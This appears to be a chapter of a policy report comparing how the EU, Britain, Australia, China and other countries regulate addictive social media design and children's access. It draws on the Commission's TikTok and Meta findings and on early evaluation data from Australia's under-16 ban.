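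TikTok's main app has been harder to change. The Commission opened its investigation on 19 February 2024 and published preliminary findings on 6 February 2026. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) identifies endless scrolling, autoplay, notifications and the personalised feed as addictive features. The Commission alleges that TikTok breached Article 34 by failing to assess properly how these features could harm users and by disregarding signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spent on the app at night and how often people opened it. It also alleges that TikTok's protections were too weak to satisfy Article 35, because users could easily dismiss the screen-time tools and parents needed time and skill to use the parental controls.

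The Commission drew on TikTok's risk assessments and internal data, its answers to formal questions, published research, and interviews with experts, including specialists in behavioural addiction. It argued that a constant supply of new videos puts users on "autopilot", which may lead to compulsive behaviour. The link between autopilot and compulsion needs more support because, as Anderson and Wood argue, frequent use can be automatic without being addictive. The accusation about night-time use is easier to defend. TikTok's own records show when minors are watching, and the company would need to examine them to assess the risk to minors' sleep.

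The Commission wants TikTok to change the app's basic design, for example by phasing out endless scrolling, introducing effective breaks (including at night) and adapting its recommendations. *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that a TikTok spokesperson called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" and promised to challenge them by every available means. TikTok has the right to examine the Commission's file and reply before any final decision. It could offer binding changes, as it did over TikTok Lite, or contest a final decision in the EU's courts.

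Since then the Commission has made further findings against TikTok and Meta.

| Date in 2026 | Company | Subject of the preliminary finding |
|---|---|---|
| 6 February | TikTok | Addictive design |
| April | Meta | Children under 13 using Instagram and Facebook |
| 10 July | Meta | Addictive design of Instagram and Facebook |
| 24 July | TikTok | Safety of minors' accounts |
| 6 November | TikTok | "Rabbit holes" in the For You feed |

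By mid-November it had not turned any of its three findings against TikTok into a final decision.

### Harmless videos in harmful quantities

The November finding is the most ambitious because it concerns ranking by engagement itself. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, the more a user interacts with one type of video, the more of it TikTok recommends, even when the subject is sadness, isolation or body image. *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* (Martin, 2026) reports that officials believe this is the world's first enforcement action against a major platform's engagement-based recommendations.

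Investigators analysed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists and psychiatrists. They chose videos that were legal and within TikTok's rules, such as "what I eat in a day" clips, because their complaint was about repetition. Several hundred such clips in a row might harm a teenager even if one would not. This approach lets the Commission answer the charge of censorship, since TikTok could comply without deleting any videos. The case still depends on content, however, because someone has to decide that a hundred videos about dieting are a risk and a hundred about football are not. An American court would probably find that hard to reconcile with the First Amendment.

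*Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) examines TikTok's 2025 risk assessment, in which the company acknowledges that repeated exposure to what it calls "Concentrated Content" may affect wellbeing even when each video is acceptable. TikTok rated the risk "Medium-High" before its protections and "Medium" after them. But the rating covered a category of problems that also included dangerous challenges and comparison with other people, so it doesn't show how serious TikTok thought rabbit holes were.

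To support the lower rating, TikTok cited how many videos it had removed for breaking its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges, but rabbit holes can consist entirely of videos that break no rule. Its main protection against them is "dispersion", software that avoids recommending a series of similar videos. TikTok does not state in the assessment how much repetition the software allows. If it only prevented two videos about sadness from appearing in a row, a teenager who watched 200 videos could still see 100 about sadness, and TikTok could truthfully report that the software was working. A useful assessment would give the share of such videos in the feeds of the most exposed users, with and without dispersion. Isola likewise criticises TikTok for reporting how many people had adopted the tools that users operate themselves, but not what effect those tools had.

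The Commission concluded that dispersion is ineffective, that refreshing the feed helps only briefly, and that the "not interested" button stops working after a while. TikTok may have had the means to measure such effects precisely. Martin describes an internal review, first reported by Bloomberg, which found that TikTok had kept about 10% of its users in a control group that did not receive changes intended to prevent repeated exposure. The group included Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2022 after the app had shown him a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. His death cannot show whether the changes would have protected him, but comparing the control group with other users could show whether the changes reduced exposure and, if TikTok had also surveyed its users, whether they improved mood.

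As a remedy, the Commission wants TikTok to rely on what users say they want instead of signals such as viewing time. Milli and colleagues provide some experimental support for this in a study that re-sorted Twitter users' feeds by stated preference. But that study covered adults' reactions to individual tweets, and nobody has shown that such a feed improves teenagers' mental health over months. Stated preferences may also be harmful, as when a teenager with an eating disorder asks for diet videos.

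### Meta's case

The Commission opened its investigation of Meta on 16 May 2024 and issued a preliminary finding in July 2026. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026) names the same four types of feature as the finding against TikTok and also says that Meta did not adequately assess their effects on physical and mental wellbeing. The Commission wants Meta to switch off autoplay and endless scrolling by default, introduce real breaks and make its recommendations "less engagement-oriented", according to Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026). In New Mexico, Judge Biedscheid left the same features alone because he thought regulators should deal with them.

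Verfassungsblog, a forum for constitutional lawyers, considers the finding legally contestable and mainly strategic and symbolic. The DSA does not mention endless scrolling or forbid companies to hold people's attention. The Commission therefore has to argue that the general duty to reduce risks requires these particular changes, and Meta can reply that a less drastic measure would be proportionate. The public has little with which to test the Commission's argument at this preliminary stage, because a press release contains the accusations but little of the evidence. PPC Land reports that Meta entered its defence phase in July, with no penalty imposed.

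### From a general duty to a list of rules

In 2025 the Commission issued guidelines on Article 28 to make the duty to minors more specific. They do not bind companies but set out what the Commission will look for. According to CADE's *EU guidelines on keeping children safe online under the Digital Services Act*, the guidelines tell platforms to avoid endless scrolling, streaks and daily rewards for minors, and to choose safe default settings because few users change them. Better Internet for Kids, an EU information service, says platforms should avoid relying too much on watch time when ranking content for young users, and should let them reset their feeds completely. The Knight-Georgetown Institute says the guidelines are the first regulatory framework to distinguish what users do from what they say they want.

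The European Parliament wanted firmer rules, and in December 2023 it voted 545 to 12 for a resolution on addictive design. The resolution called for a digital "right not to be disturbed" and for attention-seeking features to be off by default. In November 2025 Parliament called for restrictions on endless scrolling and engagement-driven recommendations. It also proposed a minimum age of 16 for social media, or 13 with a parent's consent, according to its *Children should be at least 16 to access social media, say MEPs*. These resolutions are not binding, because only the Commission can propose EU laws of this kind.

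The Commission proposed two laws in the autumn of 2026. The first, the KIDS Act of 17 September, would set age limits and change the design of services for everyone under 18. It would ban endless scrolling, reward tricks, notifications at night and feeds based on tracking (Stanciuc, *EU proposes Kids Act banning social media for under-13s*, 2026). The largest platforms would have to show that their services are safe for children and, according to Xinhua's *EU proposes social media ban for children under 13* (2026), submit plans for an independent audit before introducing relevant features.

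This is a large shift in the burden of proof. If nobody knows whether autoplay harms children, the Commission has to build a case against it under the DSA, whereas under the KIDS Act the same uncertainty could keep a new feature off the market. The rule also has a drawback, because it can be impossible to prove that a feature is safe. Even an experiment with thousands of participants, like the one by Stray and colleagues, cannot rule out a small harm, let alone a large harm to a few children. Much will depend on how much evidence the auditors require.

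Officials told reporters that the TikTok investigation had directly inspired another provision, which would stop platforms from relying solely on engagement signals to recommend posts to children. The word "solely" could make that rule easy to satisfy, because a company might point to its spam filter as proof that its feed uses other signals.

### An off switch for adults

The second proposal, the Digital Fairness Act of 11 November 2026, would replace the EU's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices with a regulation, which applies directly and doesn't have to be written into each country's own law. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the Commission can itself enforce only rules that apply directly. Under the act, it could fine businesses up to 6% of their worldwide turnover. The act would cover any business that sells to consumers through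 an online interface, including services too small for the DSA's duties on risk.

One clause of the EU Digital Fairness Act would adapt consumer law to products that people do not pay for. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, point out that the clause would count continuing to use a service as a "transactional decision", the type of choice that consumer law protects from unfair influence. A design that manipulates someone into another hour of scrolling could then be unlawful even if they buy nothing.

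However, the act mainly requires an off switch for addictive features. Article 17 covers autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling, streaks and certain interactions with AI. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Digital Fairness Act* that it also covers any feature that companies design to encourage compulsive use or can reasonably foresee will encourage it. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), an adviser at European Digital Rights, a network of campaign groups, objects in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* that an off switch leaves the work to users. She compares it to the cookie banners that people click away without reading. The Commission had considered turning the features off by default for everyone, but rejected this partly because it would disrupt business models and consumers' experience. In its public consultation, 58% of those who supported EU action preferred having to opt in. That figure is weak evidence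 of what the wider public prefers, since it leaves out everyone who opposed action or did not respond.

Meta's tests of hidden like counts support her objection, because a changed default reached far more people than an optional setting did. An off switch still lets adults who enjoy autoplay keep it, and may help the minority who already want to cut down. Most participants in the experiment by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song set limits on their own use when offered an effective tool. An off switch could do more than existing settings have done if it is as prominent and lasting as that tool, but it will probably do very little if it is four menus deep.

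Both proposals need the approval of the Parliament and the member states' governments. The Digital Fairness Act would apply 12 months after it enters into force, so it cannot require changes to any product before late 2027.

### Britain's Online Safety Act

The British government turned Woods and Perrin's proposed duty of care into law with the Online Safety Act of 2023, but split the single broad duty into narrower ones. A platform must first assess whether children are likely to use it. If they are, it must assess the risks to them, take proportionate measures to reduce those risks and keep a written record. Ofcom, the communications regulator, can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

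The act ties most of these duties to harmful content. Platforms must use proportionate systems to prevent children from encountering pornography and posts that encourage suicide, self-harm or eating disorders, and must protect them from other categories such as bullying and dangerous stunts. The risk assessment also covers persuasive design, because a company has to consider features that affect how much children use the service. The act gives autoplay as an example. But the company must assess how that extra use changes the risk from harmful content, and the act does not treat lost sleep or lost time as the main problem.

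Ofcom's codes for protecting children, in force since July 2025, follow the same pattern. A platform whose recommendations pose a risk to children should keep posts that are likely to encourage suicide, self-harm or eating disorders out of children's feeds, and make other harmful posts less prominent. Children should also be able to indicate what they do not want to see. A platform needs reliable age assurance to do this without changing adults' feeds.

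British law therefore draws almost the opposite line from Judge Kuhl's in Los Angeles. Ofcom's codes address feeds full of posts promoting eating disorders, which are hard to sue over in her court. But the codes' rules on recommendations don't help a teenager kept awake by harmless videos on autoplay, even though that teenager could sue in Los Angeles. The act also treats a company that follows the codes' measures as having met the corresponding duties. This safe harbour gives companies certainty but little reason to go further when their own assessment finds a risk that the codes overlook.

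The government consulted in 2026 on whether to fill this gap by restricting features such as endless scrolling and streaks, and whether to set a minimum age. It then announced a ban on social media for under-16s. *European Commission unveils EU KIDS Act* (LaCasse) mentions the ban as a precedent for the EU's proposal. In September 2026, *European Commission set to push social media restrictions, safety requirements into law* (Smalley, 2026) listed Britain among the countries that had introduced such bans or announced plans to do so. The government made its decision before there were any results from the Bradford trial, which tests a one-hour limit on pupils of nearly the same ages. An age limit alone also doesn't change the feeds of 16- and 17-year-olds.

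### Who checks the assessments

A company that assesses its own risks has a reason to find them small, so the DSA adds several checks. An independent auditor must examine each of the largest platforms every year, and the platforms must publish their assessments and the auditors' reports, though they can remove confidential passages. But each platform chooses and pays its own auditor. Isola could identify the gaps in TikTok's assessment because it was public, but could not work out how TikTok had reached its ratings. Britain does not require an annual outside audit. Ofcom can demand a company's records and appoint an expert to examine them, but the scrutiny depends on Ofcom's time and priorities.

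The Commission can go further than an auditor because it can demand internal documents and run its own tests. Officials told Martin that they had spent two and a half years building their methods for the TikTok case and must keep them secret so that platforms cannot learn to evade them. One official added that they had not needed access to the algorithm. Secrecy may be sensible for tests the Commission plans to repeat, but it prevents other scientists from checking whether the 20,000 videos were typical of what teenagers see.

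Under Article 40, independent researchers have been able since October 2025 to apply to a national regulator, which vets them and can require a large platform to provide unpublished data for research on systemic risks. The detailed rules include the results of A/B tests among the data they can request. These results could matter more than any survey, because companies have run thousands of randomised experiments on their designs. However, researchers cannot make a company run a test, and most of the existing tests measured engagement, not mental health.

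Platforms have been slow to give researchers access even to public data. In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that both Meta and TikTok had made this access too burdensome. Two months later it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers. British researchers have weaker rights, because the Online Safety Act gave them no access to data and a 2025 law only allows ministers to create an access scheme.

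### How much proof the regulator needs

To prove a breach of Article 34, the Commission has to show that TikTok overlooked or misjudged a foreseeable risk. To prove a breach of Article 35, it has to show that the company's measures were not reasonable, proportionate and effective. Neither requires proof that TikTok made anyone ill, so mixed evidence of harm does not excuse a failure to study the risk. The finding that TikTok ignored night-time use would stand even if later research found that the effect on sleep was small.

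The size of the harm matters again when the Commission demands a remedy, because the remedy must be proportionate. Requiring TikTok to count how many minors are watching at 2 am would cost the company little and needs little evidence to justify. Phasing out endless scrolling for millions of adults would cost far more in lost revenue and inconvenience people who like it, and no public experiment has isolated the feature's effect on mental health. The Commission's case is strongest on assessment and weakest on this kind of redesign. It could strengthen the case for redesign by making a platform remove the feature for a random group of users and measure their sleep and wellbeing. The results would also help it decide what to demand of other companies.

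### What has changed in the products

TikTok Lite no longer offers rewards in the EU, and users of the largest platforms can choose a feed that does not rely on profiling. Beyond that, the addictive-design cases had produced no binding change by mid-November 2026. TikTok Lite was an easier target because its rewards were new, were available in only two countries and brought in little money. The For You feed is TikTok's main product, so the company has strong reason to use all the time the procedure allows.

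American litigation has moved faster in this respect, since Meta's settlement requires it to introduce new limits on teenagers' use by late February 2027. But those limits cover only minors, whereas the Commission is asking for changes that would affect adults too.

Dittmer (2026), in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media*, argues that lasting change requires binding design rules, and cites two Amnesty International studies that found that TikTok led children who watched videos about mental health towards depressive and suicidal content. In September, a senior Commission official told Brandstätter (2026), in *Online platforms could face child-safety dos and don’ts list, EU official says*, that a list of dos and don'ts could speed up enforcement of the DSA. An inspector can check in a minute whether an app scrolls endlessly for a 15-year-old, while the Commission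 took two years to argue that TikTok should have seen the danger. But a list covers only the features its drafters thought of, and a company could replace a banned streak with another reason to return every day. The general duty in Articles 34 and 35 would still apply to the replacement.

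## Age limits and time limits in Australia, China and elsewhere

Governments can also keep children off platforms or cap their hours. Australia has barred under-16s from holding social media accounts since 10 December 2025, and China has set fixed limits on children's gaming since 2019. If the children actually leave, researchers could use such laws to study what happens when a whole age group leaves a platform together, which they cannot learn from deactivation studies.

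### What Australia's law covers

The law applies to services that exist in significant part to let people interact and post material. It exempts those designed mainly for messaging, calling, gaming, education, health and a few other uses, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Online Safety (Age-Restricted Social Media Platforms) Rules, 2025 enters into force*. The regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, has focused on ten platforms: Facebook, Instagram, Kick, Reddit, Snapchat, Threads, TikTok, Twitch, X and YouTube.

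Australian law requires platforms to take "reasonable steps" to stop under-16s from having accounts, and a court can fine a company up to A$49.5 million if it doesn't. Children and parents face no penalty. To prove a breach, the regulator has to show that the company's systems were inadequate, not just that some 14-year-olds are on Snapchat. The law bans accounts but not viewing, so a child can still watch YouTube without logging in.

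The government based its case partly on persuasive design. In an explanatory statement, the Australian Government (2025) linked harm to recommendation algorithms, endless feeds, notifications and like counts, though it described the evidence as showing an association. In March 2026 it added such features to the definition of the services covered by the ban, and all ten platforms still met that definition. A service now falls under the ban only if it recommends material using information about the user, or offers logged-in users an endless feed, feedback such as like counts, or time-limited features.

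### How children kept their accounts

Platforms removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts in the first half of December, according to eSafety's *Platforms restrict access to 4.7 million under-16 accounts across Australia*, and had blocked more than 300,000 others by early March. The accounts outnumber Australia's roughly two million people aged 10 to 15 because many children had several, including some they no longer used.

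The law does not prescribe how platforms must check ages. The regulator, eSafety, recommends combining several methods, such as software that infers age from behaviour, age estimates from a photograph of the face, and checks against bank records or an identity document. Its *Social Media Minimum Age* (2026) reports that at least one platform invited users who had already said they were under 16 to take an age check in case they had made a mistake. Many 14- and 15-year-olds were likely to pass, because facial estimation makes more errors close to the age limit. Some platforms also allowed ten or more attempts at the same test, when good practice is no more than five.

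Repeated attempts matter a great deal. Suppose a 15-year-old has a 20% chance of passing one facial check, and that each attempt is independent. The chance of passing at least once is

1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67% in five attempts, and 1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89% in ten.

Attempts with the same face are not fully independent, so the true figures would be lower, but children can change the lighting or put on make-up. A second check of a different kind would help more than a tighter cap on attempts.

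Most children did not need tricks. In a survey three months after the ban began, half of those who still had an account (50.2%) said a platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age. Stanford Tech Impact and Policy Center's *Australia's Age Ban, Three Months In* singles this out as the number to remember. Another 37.1% had an account that listed them as 16 or over, and 18.2% said the check had got their age wrong. Only 10.9% had help from a parent, and 7.4% used a VPN, which hides the country a person is connecting from. (Children could give more than one reason.)

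Parents who tried to report their own children sometimes failed. In one of the regulator's examples, a platform asked a mother for a lawyer's letter to prove she was the parent. In March the regulator was investigating Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube, and hoped to decide on enforcement by the middle of the year. The investigations were still under way at the end of July, according to Xinhua's *Social media use among Australian under-16s falling since ban implemented* (2026).

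### What the official evaluation has measured

The regulator, eSafety, surveyed 4,121 children and one parent of each just before the ban, and will follow them for two years. Its *Early days, early insights* (2026) reports on the 803 children aged 10 to 15 who answered again in March and April 2026. All the changes in the table were statistically significant.

| | Before the ban | Three months after |
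|---|---|---|
| Had an account on one of the ten platforms | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Used one of the ten in the past four weeks | 85.9% | 81.5% |
| Used messaging services at least daily | 40.5% | 52.3% |
| Played online video games every day | 26.4% | 29.0% |
| Thought most children their age use social media | 85.1% | 74.0% |
| Thought children without social media are missing out | 43.3% | 36.3% |
| Parents of users who did not know their child used social media | 23.3% | 33.3% |

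Wellbeing, psychological distress, self-esteem and sleep quality did not change. Nor did children's own reports of problematic use, or how often they felt they used social media. It would be a mistake to conclude from this that social media is harmless, because so few children stopped using it. Suppose that leaving these platforms improves a child's wellbeing by 0.3 SD, which is generous compared with the results of most deactivation studies. The share of children using them fell by 4.4 percentage points, so the average gain across all the children would be

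0.3 × 0.044 ≈ 0.013 SD.

A survey of 803 children, using eSafety's strict threshold, can reliably detect a change as small as about 0.1 SD if children's scores on the two surveys correlate at about 0.6. The expected gain is roughly an eighth of that. Even if every lost account were counted as a child who had left, the gain would be only about 0.03 SD.

The evaluation also has no comparison group, because the ban covers the whole country. The first survey ran into the summer holidays and the second took place in term time, which probably explains why children reported doing more homework. The children were a few months older by the second survey, and use normally rises with age, so the ban may have prevented some new use that a before-and-after comparison does not show.

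A study in the British Medical Journal, led from the University of Newcastle in Australia, followed 408 adolescents aged 12 to 17, including some whom the ban did not cover, which allows a rough comparison. Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026) reports that daily use stayed level among 12- and 13-year-olds, fell slightly among 14- and 15-year-olds and rose among those over 16. If use would also have risen in the younger groups without the ban, the ban had a somewhat larger effect than the changes in their own use indicate. Still, more than 85% of the under-16s continued to use the restricted platforms. Between 15% and 19% of the adolescents reported using a fake account.

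An earlier survey of parents had more encouraging results, with the share of children with accounts falling from 49.7% to 31.3%. That survey included younger children, but parents may also have missed some accounts. In the later survey, a third of parents whose children used social media were unaware of it.

### Isolation and displacement

Before the ban, 43.8% of the children expected it to affect them badly. Three months after it began, 19.9% said it had, 11.5% said it had helped, and 65.4% had noticed no effect. Among those who complained, one teenager felt "more isolated and distant from everyone in my life", and others had lost touch with group chats about sport and schoolwork. The sample was too small to separately analyse children in remote areas, or gay and transgender children, who may depend more on friends they know online.

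Supporters of the ban can reply that leaving social media isolates people mostly when they leave alone, as Bursztyn and colleagues found with American students. The Australian survey gives this some support, since fewer children now think that those without social media are missing out. But patchy enforcement removes the advantage of having everyone leave together. About 37% of the children had an account both before and after the ban, while 13% went from having one to having none, so almost three times as many kept an account as lost one. One teenager said, "It's unfair just because I follow the rules I miss out."

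Displacement to other services is harder to judge. In March the regulator had seen no significant migration to services outside the ban, and suggested that too few of a child's friends use the smaller apps. The later survey found more children on Pinterest (16.6% before, 21.8% after) and BeReal, as well as more messaging and gaming. Some of this may be seasonal, and it is not obviously bad, since a child who moves from TikTok to a group chat with classmates can keep up with friends without an engagement-optimised feed. But children who move to less supervised services may be worse off, and parents who believe the ban has worked are less likely to notice.

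### Privacy and the High Court

A platform cannot identify users under 16 without judging everyone's age. Some companies that did not trust their software to infer ages logged out all their Australian users and made them pass an age check to get back in. Australian law limits the intrusion. Platforms cannot make government identity documents the only option, and they must destroy the information they collect for age checks once they have used it. These rules reduce the risk of a leak, but adults still have to prove their age to take part in public discussion.

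In November 2026 the High Court, Australia's highest, heard two challenges to the ban. The Digital Freedom Project, a rights group in Sydney, argued that the ban denies young Australians the constitution's implied freedom of political communication. Reddit raised both privacy and political expression, and said it did not belong in the same category as the other platforms, according to ABC News' *Australia's highest court hears challenges to social media ban for children* (2026). Its lawyer called the ban a "profound restriction on political debate", as AsiaOne's *Reddit blasts 'inept' Australian social media ban as challenge airs in court* (2026) reports. The communications minister, Anika Wells, replied that the government was defending a child's right to be free from harm. Children can still read much of what is on these platforms without an account, so the ban mainly restricts posting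 and replying.

### The digital duty of care

Many Australian researchers wanted a different law. In an open letter in October 2024, more than 140 academics and other experts called a ban "too blunt an instrument" and asked for rules on the platforms' systems. They argued that a ban gives companies no reason to make their products safer for the children who will use them anyway. Renee Jones, whose son was originally a plaintiff in the High Court case, is afraid of what social media can do to young people but thinks a ban will leave them ignorant of how to use it safely.

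Parliament passed a broader law, the Digital Duty of Care Act, on 25 November 2026. Smalley (2026), in *Australia passes tough legislation requiring big tech to preempt foreseeable harms*, reports that platforms will have to assess their risks in writing every year, including risks from major design changes such as endless scrolling, and let users opt out of algorithmic feeds. The duty also covers games, apps and AI chatbots, which would include some of the services children might use instead. Telecompaper's *Australia introduces Digital Duty of Care bill for online platforms* reports that the bill proposed penalties of up to A$109.2 million, which is more than twice the maximum under the ban.

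The act is closer than the ban to what Woods and Perrin proposed in Britain, but much of it concerns harmful material. The Point's *What is the Digital Duty of Care, and will it work?* (2026) says the act aims to protect people from "seriously harmful material and conduct". The bill treated design separately. The Senate Environment and Communications Legislation Committee's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026) has a section on "design features with negative behavioural impacts" and on whether the standards should differ for children and adults.

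### China's limits on design and on hours

China regulates both the design of products and the time minors spend on them. Its revised Law on the Protection of Minors, in effect since June 2021, forbids companies to provide minors with products or services that induce addiction. Rules that took effect in March 2022 prohibit recommendation algorithms that lead users into addiction or excessive spending, and require companies to let people turn off personalised recommendations. The EU's requirement to offer a feed without profiling took effect more than a year later.

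Since 2024 Chinese regulations have also required a "minors' mode" on phones and apps. Official guidelines set a default of one hour a day for children under 16 and two hours for those aged 16 and 17, with no use between 10 pm and 6 am. Parents can change the limits and usually have to switch the mode on themselves. In 2021 Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, introduced a limit of 40 minutes a day for users it knew to be under 14.

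China's gaming rules are stricter. From November 2019, minors could play online games for up to 90 minutes on most days and three hours on public holidays, but not between 10 pm and 8 am. In September 2021 the government cut this to one hour, from 8 to 9 pm, only on Fridays, weekends and public holidays. Companies must check players' real names against an official identity system. Tencent, China's largest games company, told investors that minors accounted for 0.7% of the time people spent on its games in China that September, down from 6.4% a year earlier. But a child who plays on a grandparent's account counts as an adult in those figures.

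The best independent test used records of play instead of registered ages. In a 2023 paper in *Nature Human Behaviour*, David Zendle and colleagues examined about seven billion hours of play across tens of thousands of games in China before and after the 2019 rules. They found no fall in heavy gaming, which they defined as more than four hours a day on six days a week. An account was 1.14 times as likely to show heavy play in a given week after the rules as before.

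The study's data did not identify children, so it could have missed a real effect on them. If minors made up a tenth of heavy players and the rules halved their number, heavy play would fall by only 5% overall, and a slightly larger rise among adults would hide it. The study also covers only the 2019 rules, not the much tighter ones of 2021, and it did not measure mental health. It is good evidence that the first limits did not transform gaming in China, but weak evidence about how much individual children cut down.

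In 2011, South Korea introduced a narrower rule that barred under-16s from online games between midnight and 6 am. The government decided to abolish it in 2021. Lee, Kim and Hong estimated in 2017 that the rule had increased teenagers' sleep by about a minute and a half a night. Teenagers who could not play games at 1 am could still use other entertainment, such as videos.

### Countries that followed

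Other governments copied Australia's age limit before it had results. By June 2026 Britain, France, Spain, Greece, Norway and Türkiye had taken steps towards similar legislation, according to Xinhua. France's National Assembly had voted in January for a ban on social media for under-15s. Denmark's government agreed with other parties in November 2025 on a minimum age of 15, with parents able to give permission from 13. These political commitments and bills did not themselves bind any platform. EU countries have limited power to enforce such rules against the largest platforms, which the European Commission supervises. The proposed KIDS Act could also replace national limits with a common one.

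Malaysia's Online Safety Act, a general law that took effect on 1 January 2026, requires large platforms to protect children. In November 2025, the government announced that it would also stop under-16s from opening accounts, using checks against official identity documents. These checks are harder to evade than checks based on a photograph of the user's face, but they link a person's legal identity to their account, which is a serious concern for anyone who criticises the government.

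Brazil has gone furthest in regulating design for minors while allowing them to stay on platforms. Its Digital Statute of the Child and Adolescent, Law 15.211 of 2025, has been in force since March 2026 and applies to any online service that minors are likely to use. Under-16s can keep social media accounts, which Australians of the same age are supposed to lose, but the accounts must be linked to a parent's. Companies must by default limit features that artificially prolong use, including autoplay, rewards for time spent and notifications. They must also provide controls over personalised recommendations, including a way to switch them off. The law bans using profiling to target advertisements at minors, and selling them loot boxes (paid-for random prizes in video games). A company can be fined up to 10% of its group's Brazilian revenue, with a cap of 50 million reais (about $9 million)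 for each breach. That cap is small for Meta or Google, but courts can also suspend a service.

### Removing the child or changing the product

Unlike a design rule, a ban keeps children off platforms and leaves the design unchanged. One strong argument for a ban is that no public experiment has shown which design feature damages mental health, so a government that bans autoplay may have picked the wrong feature. A ban on access doesn't require the government to know which feature is harmful, but it also deprives children of any benefits they get from the platforms, including contact with friends.

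Whether a ban or a design rule works better depends on how many children each reaches. Suppose every child who uses these platforms suffers the same harm, and the harm stops when they leave. In its first three months, Australia's ban coincided with a fall in the share of children using the platforms from 85.9% to 81.5%, a loss of about 5% of users. A design rule that reached every child would match that by reducing the harm to each by 5%. If better age checks eventually removed 60% of users, a design rule would have to reduce the harm by 60%, and no experiment on a feed or a single feature has produced an effect close to that size. If one counts only the harm, a ban is therefore better than a design rule when enforcement is strong, but not when it is weak.

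A design rule that applies only to minors, like those in Meta's settlement with the American states, depends on the same age checks as a ban, so it also fails to protect a 14-year-old whose account lists their age as 18. Only a rule that covers every user avoids this problem, but it limits adults who may be happy with their feeds. Another weakness of a ban is that Australians can open an account at sixteen with all the features that the government considered too dangerous for them at fifteen.

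The two approaches can also work together. Under Australia's March 2026 definition, a platform that removed personalised recommendations, endless feeds, like counts and time-limited features would fall outside the ban and could admit children again. This gives companies an incentive to change their products, though they would lose the features that keep young users watching. The incentive will stay weak as long as most children can keep their accounts despite the ban.
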